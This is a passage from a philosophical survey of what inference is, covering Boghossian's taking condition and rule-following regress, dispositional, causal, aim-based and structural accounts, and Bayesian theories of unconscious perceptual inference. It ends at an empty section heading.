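Wright would give up the assumption that all inference is rule-following. Boghossian regards that assumption as part of the idea of deductive inference, and supports it with an example from physics. The example has two premises: if x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, then x has no Cauchy surface, and x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time. A reader who knows next to nothing about either term can still be sure that if the premises are true, x has no Cauchy surface. Boghossian thinks that only her acceptance of a general rule could explain her confidence. The example shows that she is responding to the argument's form rather than its subject, but not that she has a state representing that form, which the regress requires.

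Wright acknowledges that this choice doesn't stop the regress about judging that a rule's condition holds, since even an inference that follows no rule needs rationally accepted premises. The choice also means he must explain what makes invalid reasoning count as inference.

Another option is to deny that accepting a rule involves representing it. Wittgenstein writes at the end of section 219, "I obey the rule blindly", and Boghossian takes this to mean that the most basic rule-following must happen without any representation of what the rule requires. Accepting a rule might then be a disposition. A person disposed to reason by modus ponens can draw the conclusion without inferring that she should, just as a glass breaks without inferring that it should.

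Boghossian rejects this option partly because of Kripke's objections to dispositions, and partly because of an argument of his own. Suppose someone who accepts modus ponens considers a pair of premises and is disposed to draw the conclusion, but the telephone rings and she never draws it. Her acceptance of the rule explains why she was disposed to draw it. Since nothing explains itself, Boghossian concludes that accepting the rule is different from having the disposition. A defender of dispositions could answer that a general disposition can explain a particular one, as a glass's fragility explains why it would break if someone struck its rim. But Boghossian also says that her acceptance rationalises what she is disposed to do, and it is harder to see how a disposition could do this.

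After rejecting the other options, Boghossian tentatively suggests giving up the assumption that applying a rule takes an inference. On this view, which he calls primitivism, a general content can be a person's reason for believing something without any inference, and nothing more basic explains how. Boghossian's tennis player, who acts on his general intention without inferring anything, would be an example. Primitivism about applying rules goes further than the claim that mental content is irreducible, because the regress arises even if we take mental contents of every kind for granted. Boghossian admits that it isn't obvious we can make sense of the view. McHugh and Way report that he later came to regard inference itself as unanalysable, and even as a challenge to naturalism.

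Wright finds primitivism "too difficult". A chess player who follows the rule for castling must apply it to this game, in which her king and rook haven't moved and the squares between them are empty. Wright asks how she could process the rule's instructions for one new position after another without something that amounts to inference. Whatever we call this processing, he adds, it cannot be rule-following of the kind that started the regress. Primitivism meets that condition only by stipulation, since it includes no account of how the woman's acceptance of modus ponens leads her to the right conclusion in a new case.

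Boghossian and Wright disagree less than this suggests. Each way of keeping rule-following possible includes a step that a thinker takes properly without first working out that a rule requires it. They differ over whether to call that step applying a rule without inferring, or inferring without following a rule.

### Broome's alternative

John Broome thinks the right kind of disposition can explain rule-following after all. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) he argues that to reason is to operate on the contents of one's attitudes by following a rule, and so to arrive at a new attitude. In the rain example, the woman operates on what she believes about the rain and the streets and acquires a new belief about the streets. The operation is something she does, and she doesn't also need to believe that her premises support her conclusion.

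Boghossian objected that if following a rule is only having a disposition, reasoning will look like ordinary causation of some thoughts by others. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, answers that this depends on the disposition. Someone who follows a rule is disposed both to act in a certain way and to have that act seem right to her relative to the rule. A person asked to name a number at random and a person asked for 68 + 57 may both say 125, but the answer seems right relative to a rule of arithmetic only to the second person.

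Broome explains seeming right by the person's recognition that she could be wrong. If she checked her answer and it no longer seemed right, she would be disposed to give it up. Someone who answers "54" to 9 × 6 can check it by taking 6 from 60, or by asking herself again, but nothing would count as checking a number picked at random. Seeming right isn't itself a feeling, though a feeling may go with it. Broome compares it with a journey's seeming normal, which may involve no particular experience. The person also needn't think she has any reason to follow the rule. Broome's example is someone who avoids the lines on the pavement while telling himself off for being childish, even though stepping on a line would still seem wrong to him.

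On this account, Boghossian's depressive would be reasoning only if the step from fun to suffering seemed right to him relative to some rule and he were disposed to withdraw it if it failed a check. Broome also claims that his account satisfies the taking condition. On his view, a thinker who is disposed to believe the conclusion, and to have this seem right, implicitly takes the premises to support it, and believes the conclusion because of that disposition.

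The dispositional account escapes the regress at the point where she draws her conclusion, because the disposition works without her consulting a representation of the rule, so she needn't infer what the rule requires. The regress threatens to return with the phrase "relative to the rule". If the conclusion seemed right to her only because she had compared it with modus ponens and found that it fitted, the comparison would be another inference. Broome avoids this by letting subpersonal processes determine what seems right, just as they determine the exact movements of the fingers when someone signs a letter. Checking may involve following simpler rules, but it doesn't bring the regress back, because she only has to be disposed to respond to a check, and most of the time she never makes one.

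Broome's escape from the regress leaves the thinker without the reason for her step that Boghossian demands. In Boghossian's original picture, she first accepts the rule, and accepting it gives her a reason to take the step. In Broome's, a single disposition makes her take the step and makes it seem right to her. She endorses the step in that it seems right to her, but its seeming right didn't prompt her to take it. Broome thinks this endorsement is enough to make reasoning something a person does, and he can fairly say that no account of action puts every part of an act under a person's control.

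The account also needs a criterion for when a step is right by the thinker's rule, rather than merely seeming right to her. Broome cautiously proposes that a step is right if it would generally keep seeming right to her if she checked it several times. Suppose a man has learned that 7 × 8 is 54. If he checks by recalling his tables, 54 will seem right every time. If he checks by adding 7 to 49, it won't. Calling the addition the better check because it shows what multiplication requires assumes that he was following the rule for multiplication, which his dispositions were supposed to establish.

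## The view that inference is a kind of causal transition: associations, deviant causes and built-in rules

On Broome's view, a thinker can infer without first representing her premises as support for her conclusion, as long as her beliefs in the premises cause the new belief in a suitable way. The simplest causal view drops the requirement that the way be suitable, so a thinker infers q from p whenever accepting p causes her to accept q. The woman who remembers last night's rain meets this condition because remembering it made her believe that the streets are wet. A toddler or a dog could meet it as easily, and no regress starts. The view would also make inference an ordinary part of nature, though Boghossian came to doubt that it is.

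### Causes that are not inferences

The simple view counts too much as inference. For most people the thought of salt brings on the thought of pepper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* traces such associations to a creature's causal history. Once the association exists, thinking of one thing tends to bring the other to mind, even if neither gives any reason to believe anything about the other. Whole thoughts can also become associated. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a psychology experiment that leads someone to associate the thought that Donald Trump is the American president with the thought that the sun will one day explode. If she came to accept the second thought because the first had brought it on, the simple view would count this as an inference.

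A more ordinary case is harder to classify. A dinner guest sees the salt at the far end of a dim table and immediately believes that the pepper is there too. She may have inferred this from her belief that people put the two out together, or she may have moved from one thought to the other out of habit. The simple view doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Requiring a more direct causal route wouldn't help, since an association can be as direct as any inference, as in Boghossian's example of the depressive.

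In other counterexamples the premise does support the conclusion. Suppose a man realises that he has taken a double dose of cold medicine. A double dose makes the heart race, as he once read in the leaflet, but he isn't thinking of that now. The realisation frightens him, the fright makes his heart race, and he feels this and comes to believe that his heart is racing. His first belief supports and causes his second, but he didn't infer the second from the first. If he had been frightened instead by realising that he had left the gas on, he would have formed the same belief.

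This is a deviant causal chain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on believing for reasons describes as a problem for causal analyses in general. The best-known case comes from the theory of action, where many philosophers hold that people act intentionally when a belief and a desire that give them a reason to act cause them to do so. In 1973 Donald Davidson, who had defended a view of this kind, described a climber holding another on a rope. In Brewer's retelling, she is exhausted and desperate to be rid of the weight and the danger. She suddenly realises that she could do this by letting go, and the thought so unnerves her that her grip loosens and her partner falls. Her desire and belief gave her a reason to let go and caused her to do so, but she didn't let go for that reason, or intentionally at all.

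According to Brewer, the problem is that the relation between her reason and her action is causally irrelevant. A large spider on the rope might also have loosened her grip, though it would have given her no reason to drop anyone. The same is true of the man with the cold, since any sufficiently alarming news would have made his heart race. It would be surprising if the two cases needed quite different treatments. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, holds that we should presume one account covers both believing and acting for reasons.

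### Responding to support

If the problem is that support plays no part in causing the belief, an obvious fix is to require that it does. Wedgwood (2006) proposes such an account in *The normative force of reasoning*. He holds that to reason one's way to a belief is to respond directly to the fact that one's earlier mental states make it rational to form that belief. This excludes both the belief that came from fright and the association between Trump and the sun. It also requires normative facts, such as the fact that some thoughts make another thought rational, to be causes. Wedgwood expects readers to suspect that no naturalistic view of the mind could allow this, but he argues that some can.

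The account doesn't explain bad reasoning, as an example from McHugh and Way's *What is Reasoning?* (2017) shows. Someone infers that Jane had a beer from the premises that if Jane had a beer, there are none left, and that there are none left. These premises don't make the conclusion rational, so the reasoner has no support to respond to. Wedgwood offers his account as one of rational reasoning only, and suggests that fallacious reasoning is parasitic on rational reasoning, but he doesn't explain how. One could say that the bad reasoner responds to what she wrongly takes to be support, but that would bring back the taking condition, along with its own deviant causal chains.

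Even for good reasoning, sensitivity to support isn't enough. Imagine a logician who monitors a patient's beliefs and uses an electrode to give her each new belief that they support. The patient's beliefs match what she has reason to believe, but the logician is doing the reasoning. Wedgwood can exclude this case, because he requires the thinker to respond "directly" and her response to manifest a certain disposition she has. But then those further requirements are what separate the right kind of cause from the wrong kind. Wedgwood's account is informative in requiring the support to play a role in the cause, but what role it must play remains to be explained.

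### Manifesting a competence

The idea of manifesting a disposition suggests a competence account, on which a transition is an inference when it manifests the thinker's standing ability to reason. If a wave throws a strong swimmer onto the shore she was heading for, her arrival doesn't show that she can swim. Similarly, the man with the cold may be able to work out what a double dose does to the heart, but he didn't use that ability here.

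This gives the right result in his case, and it seems to do so for the right reason. But it is hard to explain what makes something a competence to reason. It can't be reliability, because people also reason from habits that regularly lead them into error. If any disposition to move from some beliefs to others counts, the account excludes too little. McHugh and Way imagine someone whom a brain haemorrhage has left with a compulsion to form certain beliefs whenever she takes there to be a reason for them. Each of these beliefs manifests a stable disposition, but the process isn't rational. To exclude her, we need to distinguish a competence from a compulsion, which is close to the distinction we started with.

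McHugh and Way distinguish reasoning from other causal transitions by its aim. They think reasoning is a functional kind, meaning that its point is part of what it is, as cutting is for a knife, and that its point is to get "fitting" attitudes. A belief is fitting when it is true, and an intention is fitting when what the person intends is worth choosing. They compare reasoning to building a house, which people can do intentionally only if they are guided by the aim of providing shelter, and contrast it with chess, which people can play without trying to win. Their account easily allows for bad reasoning, because someone can pursue an aim badly.

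McHugh and Way also use the aim to explain what Broome's account leaves out. Broome is prepared to count someone as reasoning if she follows a rule that takes her from the beliefs that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, to the belief that she hears trumpets. McHugh and Way reply that a person could follow this rule for fun, knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. Someone with a phobia might similarly follow the rule of dropping any thought that there is a spider around. In both cases a rule takes the person from one state of mind to another, but she isn't trying to get anything right.

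If a reasoner had to work out that each step would serve her aim, a regress would start again. McHugh and Way therefore say that the aim guides her through dispositions to follow particular rules, such as modus ponens, and further dispositions to adjust these when they threaten to lead her into falsehood. For instance, people normally believe what others tell them, but not when they think the speaker is a liar. Someone who believes p, and that if p then q, may notice that q is very improbable and give up p rather than accept q. A person who comes to see that affirming the consequent, the pattern in the argument about Jane's beer, can lead from truth to falsehood will stop using it, at least while she bears this in mind.

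Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn’t Good Enough*, tries to state this account exactly. A person aims at something in making a transition, on his reconstruction, if two conditions hold:

- The transition manifests a disposition.
- A higher-order disposition tends to change that disposition so that the transitions it leads to achieve the aim.

Hlobil points out that sense impressions meet both conditions. People who wear inverting glasses see everything upside down at first, but after several days their impressions become accurate again. A higher-order disposition therefore keeps their impressions accurate, yet having a visual impression isn't reasoning. Hlobil objects that the account doesn't explain why it is absurd to draw a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it, since nobody finds it absurd to see an illusion while disbelieving it. The example also shows that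 dispositions with this structure aren't sufficient for inference.

McHugh and Way can answer that reasoning, unlike seeing, is a conscious activity of the whole person, and they build this into their account from the start. They even count a conscious move from seeing that something is red to believing that it is red as reasoning, provided the person would hold back if she thought a red light was shining on it. But this answer relies on a separate condition to exclude visual impressions, and Hlobil notes that they can't use activity to exclude them, because they hold that reasoning is active because it has an aim.

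The man with the cold raises a further problem. He has all the dispositions that McHugh and Way describe: he generally wants to believe what is true, and he would drop a rule that led him astray. But these dispositions played no part in how his realisation about the medicine led to his belief about his heart. So McHugh and Way have to say that the aim must guide this particular transition, and a deviant chain can imitate guidance too. They admit that they haven't fully spelled out how an aim guides reasoning. The appeal to an aim explains a good deal about what kind of creature can reason, and it predicts how such a creature will correct itself, but it doesn't yet distinguish a reasoner's inferences from its other transitions.

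### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a more specific proposal about how people get from premises to a conclusion. They describe what kind of mental process inference is, rather than what justifies a conclusion, and they think this process is often fast and unconscious. Suppose you are so absorbed in reading Descartes that you don't consciously notice your front door open and shut. A moment later you believe that your roommate is home. She is usually at her partner's, and the person you generally hear at the door is your nosy landlord, but you know he is abroad. If the sound had only triggered an association, you should have thought of the landlord. More plausibly, you used what you knew about him to infer that your roommate was home.

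The proposal depends on the idea that thoughts have a structure like that of sentences. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into meaningful parts in a definite way, and "nas a" isn't one of them. A picture of a yellow banana has no such division, since one can cut it anywhere and each piece will still depict part of the scene. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call representations that divide like a sentence "discursive", and the arrangement of their parts "constituent structure". A bare inferential transition is then a move from one mental state to another that meets three conditions:

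1. Both states are discursive.
2. The system has a rule built into its architecture, and the states fit the two halves of the rule in virtue of their constituent structure.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

In the rain example, the woman has the thoughts IT RAINED and IF IT RAINED, THE STREETS ARE WET. (Psychologists use capitals for mental representations.) Both thoughts divide into parts as sentences do. The rule is that thoughts of the forms P and IF P THEN Q lead to the thought Q. Her first thought recurs as the "if" part of her second, so the pair matches P and IF P THEN Q, and the system produces Q, the thought THE STREETS ARE WET. The process responds to the word-like element IF and to the repetition, and would run the same way whatever the thoughts were about. This would also explain how Boghossian's reader can be sure of her conclusion about Malament-Hogarth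 space-times.

The three conditions exclude the troublesome cases. Nothing in the structure of a thought about Trump fits a rule whose output is a thought about the sun. The man with the cold never called to mind the conditional linking a double dose to a racing heart, so he lacked a premise that modus ponens requires. Even if he had, a belief caused by fright and a pounding chest would have come from an intervening factor.

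Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that the rule must be logical, meaning that it applies whatever the thoughts are about. Someone could build a system that moves from IT IS RAINING to THE STREETS ARE WET as a fixed routine. The system would be following a rule, not associating, but it wouldn't be inferring either. They say the same about rule-governed processes in early vision.

The step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is valid, but it is awkward for this view, because a rule that took every thought of the form X IS Y to X IS Z would make us credit everything with every property we can think of. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore hold that a person infers that apples are coloured only if she also has the thought that if something is red, it is coloured. Otherwise she is associating, even if it feels like an inference because she once drew the conclusion properly and has since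 got used to it. They present this as a prediction that experiments could refute. For reasoning that makes a conclusion only probable, they rely on there being some workable theory on which the mind attaches probabilities to structured thoughts.

### What "built in" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all theorists need some mental processes that are simply part of the architecture to avoid a regress. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say a rule is built into a system if, other things being equal, the system produces a representation fitting the second half of the rule whenever a representation fitting the first half occurs.

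The phrase "other things being equal" needs restricting, or any rule would pass. People generally do what they believe will get them what they want, but a further belief or desire can stop them, as when someone wants a drink but stays in because she doesn't want to get wet. A built-in rule can be stopped only by something below the level of beliefs and desires, such as a limit on memory or a neurological fault. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the resulting failures performance errors, and include cases where another system interrupts the one that has the rule. They compare these failures to those of a person with a certain kind of aphasia, who still knows English although brain damage prevents her from producing a sentence.

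For this reason, they hold that a built-in rule has to describe what the system would do if it made no performance errors, so having one is not a matter of being disposed to conform to it or of conforming to it often. A mind prone to systematic performance errors might have modus ponens built in and seldom carry it out. Another mind might regularly go from P and IF P THEN Q to Q through associations that happen to match the rule.

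Their account is closer to dispositional views than this suggests. They define a competence as a system's disposition to operate in accordance with certain rules, including those built into it, and they allow that their account is dispositional in a very loose sense of "disposition". But they deny that one can identify the rule from whatever a mind, with its faults, would actually do.

### Implicit and explicit taking

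The account also allows for something like Boghossian's taking. When modus ponens is built into the woman's thinking, she draws her conclusion because of that rule, whereas a lucky association would only accord with it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is enough for her to appreciate the rule implicitly, without representing it or having any attitude towards it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum recognise that Boghossian wanted more from inference than a built-in rule, and they illustrate this with a logician who has come to reject modus ponens. The rule is still built into her mind, so if she thinks that apples are red, and that if something is red it is coloured, she will conclude that apples are coloured. She may accept all three thoughts, but her views about logic lead her to reject the step, which most people would endorse. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a transition that the thinker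 is disposed to endorse a rich inferential transition. They explain the endorsement as a disposition to form a thought with "therefore" in it, such as "apples are red, therefore they are coloured". Unlike the conditional, this thought commits the thinker to apples being red and to their redness supporting the conclusion. They call this explicit taking, though it can be unconscious.

Explicit taking in this sense falls short of what Boghossian required. The built-in rule produces the conclusion in both the logician and the ordinary thinker, and the ordinary thinker's readiness to say "therefore" accompanies the inference but doesn't cause it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that the step itself isn't an intentional act. They find it hard to imagine that a mind like ours could attend without distraction to p and to if p then q, and decide not to draw the conclusion.

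The person in McHugh and Way's example, who finds q wildly improbable and so gives up p, seems to have such a mind. The two views are compatible if we separate thinking of a conclusion from accepting it. The rule might automatically make her think of q, which she then rejects before revising her premises. But then a bare inferential transition isn't an inference, since the thinker needn't accept the conclusion. We would still need to know what makes the thinker believe a thought the system has produced.

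### A test for telling inference from association

The most useful part of the proposal may be its test, which gives a definite meaning to the charge of "mere association", which people also make against language models. Experimenters can weaken an association by extinction, which means presenting one item without the other. If a dog salivates at a bell, they ring it repeatedly without bringing food. They can also use counterconditioning, in which the bell comes before something unpleasant. Neither procedure gives the dog a reason for anything, whereas inferences change in response to evidence and argument. If you learned that bananas are really red and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that a thing is yellow from its being a banana.

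The test applies to the guest who saw the salt. Suppose someone tells her that the host is allergic to pepper and keeps none in the house. If she had inferred that the pepper was on the table, she should give up that belief and see no reason to form it again at the next dinner there. If she had only associated salt with pepper, seeing salt would still make her think of pepper until she had seen salt without pepper often enough.

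An association can also have a rational origin. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone who eats a banana every morning and thinks every evening about the next day's breakfast. In time, the thought that he will eat a banana tomorrow comes to trigger the thought that he will eat something yellow. The second thought follows from the first, given that bananas are yellow, but once the association has formed, it operates independently of that fact.

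They also cite experiments in which inference and association predict different results. People who go through a humiliating initiation to join a group tend to like the group more than people who join without one. If they were only associating, they should like the group less, because they would connect it with the unpleasantness. The explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, is that they reason, "I am not stupid. If I had gone through that for a mediocre group, I would be stupid. So the group is excellent." In a 1964 study, the effect disappeared in people with lowered self-esteem, as expected if they lacked the first premise. This evidence is only as good as the dissonance explanation, which assumes that people make an argument none of them reports.

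A 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues isolates the form of the argument more directly. Participants saw a conditional, "If p then q", for two and a half seconds. They then saw p for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly to notice it consciously. This made q easier to process. A hidden q did not make p easier to process, although the conditional had already brought both to mind. Associations should ideally work in both directions, so the asymmetry favours a process that respects modus ponens. But the result concerns how readily a conclusion comes to mind, not whether anyone came to believe it.

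A link that survives extinction may still be an association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* report that extinction isn't very effective in evaluative conditioning, where people come to like or dislike something because of what it has appeared with. Only a link that no amount of extinction or counterconditioning can affect is clearly not an association. A transition that fails this test for association isn't necessarily an inference, since the fixed routine from rain to wet streets would fail it too. Evidence can also affect associations indirectly. For example, constantly thinking that Molly owns a dog could strengthen the link between Molly and dogs.

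When evidence leads you to give up the premise that bananas are yellow, you still reason by modus ponens. Even a logician who argues herself out of believing in modus ponens goes on making the transition. So the test shows whether a belief depends on premises that the thinker can revise, but it doesn't show that the rule she uses to draw her conclusion from them is itself open to reason.

### Rules without an answer to Kripke, and reasons without structure

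Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set aside Kripke's doubts about rules, but their definition of "built in" makes this hard to do. Suppose a man reasons by modus ponens with short conditionals but can't keep track of any conditional longer than a hundred words, and so draws no conclusion from it. They would say that modus ponens is built in and that his memory is too limited to apply it to longer conditionals. A sceptic could propose that the built-in rule is to use modus ponens for conditionals of up to a hundred words and to draw no conclusion from longer ones. This rule describes everything the man does, and he never makes a mistake if it is the rule he follows.

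They do have a reply to a cruder rival, a rule that includes a clause about blows to the head. Suppose a blow makes someone go from the premises of a modus ponens argument to the thought that Bob Dylan is Jesus. The blow works through the brain and has no psychological explanation, so the result is a performance error and the clause isn't part of the built-in rule. This reply is less convincing when applied to memory. Neural events also cause the transitions the man gets right, and his memory is at work in both short and long arguments. To say that it interferes in the long ones, we need to know how the system normally works, and that seems to depend on which rule it has.

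Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that there will be some indeterminacy about which rules are built in, but they hold that there is still a natural difference between making an error and following a bizarre rule. The concession does little harm to their account of what inference is. The man's step from rain to wet streets depends on the structure of his thoughts whether he follows modus ponens or its hundred-word rival, so it is an inference either way. But the indeterminacy leaves open which rule he follows, and therefore whether he makes a mistake when he draws no conclusion from a long conditional.

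Their demand for structured states is more controversial. They acknowledge that some theorists deny that mental representations have constituent structure, and they defend the assumption mainly by what it lets them explain. Levy's *Who is a Reasoner?* discusses a case of Susanna Siegel's that challenges it. You usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you have had enough after one, and you come to believe that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, you are responding to its saltiness, its greasy look, its reminding you of someone you dislike who loves pepperoni, and moral arguments against eating meat whose force you have suddenly felt. You haven't classified the pizza as salty or greasy. Even so, if you learned that the person you dislike now avoids pepperoni, your conclusion would weaken.

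Siegel calls this an inference, and Levy agrees that it is reasoning. It responds to new information, which suggests that it isn't a simple association, but it seems to have no sentence-like premises for a logical rule to work on. Inferences based on similarity raise the same difficulty. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could answer that you do have the premises as unconscious thoughts, or that you aren't inferring. An invented example can't settle which answer is right, but trying to extinguish such a reaction in an experiment might help.

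Levy drops the requirement that the premises be explicit. He holds that someone reasons if we can properly represent her as if she were going through a fully conscious, explicit process, and he sets out conditions for when we can. This easily covers the pizza case, but it leaves open what actually happens when the saltiness, the grease and the moral arguments lead you to your conclusion, and so how that differs from their merely putting you off your food. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can answer that question for structured thoughts, because the rule responds to their structure.

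## Inference below the level of the person, in minds and in networks

You could have noticed the grease and saltiness that put you off the pizza, but vision may depend on steps that nobody could notice. Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, proposed that what we see is the conclusion of an unconscious inference from the stimulation of our senses. Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, quote a passage from 1867 in which he says that the processes behind perception resemble inferences in their outcomes, because they take us from an effect on our senses to an idea of its cause. But Kiefer (2017) reports in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that Helmholtz questioned whether perception has "conclusions" in the ordinary sense of the word.

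The theory is meant to explain how we see one definite thing when the light reaching the eye could have come from many different things. For example, a drawing of a grey disc, bright at the top and dark at the bottom, could show a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. People normally see a bump, but if they turn the page upside down they see a hollow.

Since the 1990s, psychologists have explained such effects with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities given evidence. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. To calculate it, multiply the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to 1.

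Suppose, with invented numbers, that the visual system gives a probability of 0.9 to light from above and 0.6 to bumps rather than hollows, and treats these as independent. Suppose also that a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below produces a disc that is bright at the top with probability 0.8, and that the other two combinations never do.

| Scene | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
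|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.93 |
| Hollow, light from below | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.07 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hollow, light from above | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The image rules out two of the scenes but fits the other two equally well, so the choice between them depends on the priors, and the system settles on a bump. When the page is upside down, the disc is bright at the bottom, so the image fits the two scenes it had ruled out and rules out the other two. The products of prior and likelihood are then 0.048 for a bump lit from below and 0.288 for a hollow lit from above, so the posterior for a hollow is 0.86. The assumption about light outweighs the preference for bumps. Researchers can estimate such priors from what people see. Stone (2011) did this for 171 children in *Children's Bayesian Priors*, using 20 shaded images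 that could look convex or concave.

### Subpersonal and subdoxastic

Nobody who sees the bump does this calculation. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations of what people do and feel from explanations of what happens in their brains and nervous systems. If a woman snatches her hand off a stove because it hurts, the pain explains her action at the personal level, and Dennett thought nothing more could be said at that level about how the pain moved her. An account of the signals in her nerves belongs to the subpersonal level. Kiefer notes that "subpersonal" originally distinguished these kinds of explanation, and that philosophers later used it for states inside special-purpose subsystems.

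Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) describes subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. We can't normally become conscious of them, and they can't combine with most of our beliefs to yield new ones. Beliefs, by contrast, are "inferentially promiscuous", since any belief can combine with almost any other to yield a new one. Stich imagines someone whose language system stores a certain grammatical rule, and who believes that if this rule holds, Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar is seriously mistaken. If she also believed that the rule held, she could conclude that Chomsky was mistaken. But the stored rule only helps her to understand sentences, so she doesn't draw that conclusion.

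The assumption that light comes from above seems to be isolated in the same way, and it also seems unaffected by what the viewer knows. Someone who knows that the drawing is flat ink on paper still sees a bump. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Unconscious Inference*, conscious thought can examine the scene that vision delivers but can't influence how vision produces it.

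Kiefer replies that some beliefs also have few uses in inference. A state that represents an edge at one point in the visual field will have few because of what it is about. He also disputes that such states are isolated, citing evidence that activity in higher areas of the brain alters early visual processing. Stich's distinction can still hold, because influence from higher areas doesn't make the stored assumption available for reasoning about anything else.

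### Whether the visual system literally infers

Kiefer argues that perception involves inference in the full sense. He adapts Gilbert Harman's account, in which inferring means making one's view more coherent while changing it as little as possible. For Kiefer, a transition counts as inference if it tends to lead from truths to truths and would do so in other circumstances too. The thinker doesn't need to think that one thought supports another, or to follow a rule that responds to the structure of her thoughts.

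His main example is a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit is either on or off and stands for a hypothesis that is either true or false. The probability that a unit switches on depends on its inputs from other units, each multiplied by a weight, and on a threshold of its own. If x is the sum of these, the probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Bayes's rule has exactly this form when x is the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. In the example of the disc, the two scenes that fit the image have prior odds of 0.54 to 0.04, or 13.5 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithms are about 2.6 and 0, so p is 0.93, as in the table. A unit whose threshold reflects the prior and whose weights reflect the likelihoods therefore applies Bayes's rule whenever it switches on or off, though the network contains no statement of the rule. As the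 whole network settles, its hypotheses come to fit the input and one another better.

On this view it is hard to separate inference from association. The probability that the streets are wet given that it has rained measures how strongly rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet, and it also largely determines how strongly an animal or a person will come to associate the two. Kiefer accepts that simple inductions may be indistinguishable from associations. But he rejects the claim that associations run equally in both directions, because a connection from one brain cell to another strengthens when the second fires just after the first, not just before it. If he is right, the one-way effect that Reverberi and colleagues found with hidden premises is weaker evidence against association than it seemed.

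Kiefer's account has trouble explaining bad reasoning because it makes rationality part of what inference is. He suggests that people who reason badly are often reasoning well about the wrong problem. On this view, someone who ignores how rare a disease is when interpreting a test result is applying Bayes's rule correctly, but as if half the population had the disease. This explains some errors well, but it makes it hard for any systematic error to count as evidence against his account. Ludwig and Munroe hold instead that conforming to Bayes's rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring.

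In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi denies that the visual system infers at all. Orlandi's book *The Innocent Eye* offers the comparison of an optical smoke detector, which works because smoke deflects light. Adding that the detector represents this fact would explain nothing. Similarly, on Orlandi's view, evolution and experience have wired the visual system to respond in ways that suit a world lit from above. What Bayesians call priors are biases in this wiring, and the only representation is the resulting percept.

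Rescorla, in a review of *The Innocent Eye*, answers with experiments in which experience changes the priors. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst altered people's assumption that light comes from above by putting them in an environment lit from a different direction. In a 2007 experiment by Ernst, people handled objects whose stiffness was correlated with their brightness, and their perception came to reflect the correlation. Rescorla argues that if priors are real, we can explain why a particular experience has a particular effect on what people see, whereas Orlandi can say only that the system's wiring has changed.

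Orlandi also objects that Bayesian models assume what they should explain. They explain how vision chooses between a bump and a hollow, but not why it considers only those two out of endless possibilities. Orlandi thinks the incoming light must narrow the possibilities, and if it can narrow them to two, it could narrow them to one. Rescorla points out that a physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the force on it without explaining the force. Orlandi replies that the comparison fails, because the Bayesian explanation of how vision reduces uncertainty starts from a list of hypotheses that someone has already reduced. This is a fair objection to Bayesian models as a complete theory of vision. But the example of the disc requires only that priors play a part once the list is short, and the objection doesn't rule that out.

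The experiments on adaptation favour Rescorla over the simplest version of the smoke detector view, but they don't show that the brain computes with probabilities. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, consider realism about such computation unwarranted, because they find the Bayesian approach no simpler, no more unifying and no more rational than its rivals.

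Ludwig and Munroe raise a different objection, that an inference needs a subject who takes the premises to support the conclusion. To infer an object's size from its distance and the angle it fills at the eye, the subject would need the concepts of angle, distance and multiplication. The person isn't the subject here, since children and animals see the sizes of things without having these concepts. A visual subsystem doesn't have them either, because having a concept means being able to use it in other areas. They conclude that these processes only resemble inferences, though describing them as inferences helps scientists predict illusions and see what each part of the system contributes.

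They add a dilemma about what explains the subsystem's inferences. If further inferences do, a regress begins. If something else does, that could explain the person's perception directly, without the inferences. But Rescorla's point about the planet applies here too, since forces still explain the planet's motion after someone explains the forces.

Boghossian excludes the visual system because he thinks inferring is an act for which a person is responsible, and this reason doesn't depend on how the system works. In a passage that Wright quotes, he also limits his subject to reasoning where the person is, or can become, aware of why he moves from some beliefs to others. Rescorla agrees that perception isn't like this. In a 2015 paper that Ludwig and Munroe quote, he says that the perceptual system makes the inferences, and that there is no good sense in which the thinker herself makes them.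 A painter may notice the light reaching her eye, but she can't find out how her visual system got from it to the colour of a wall. So Boghossian could accept all of Rescorla's science. Kiefer, however, disagrees with Boghossian about inference itself, because he thinks it belongs to the whole person even when it is automatic and unconscious.

### Ten names and ten predicates

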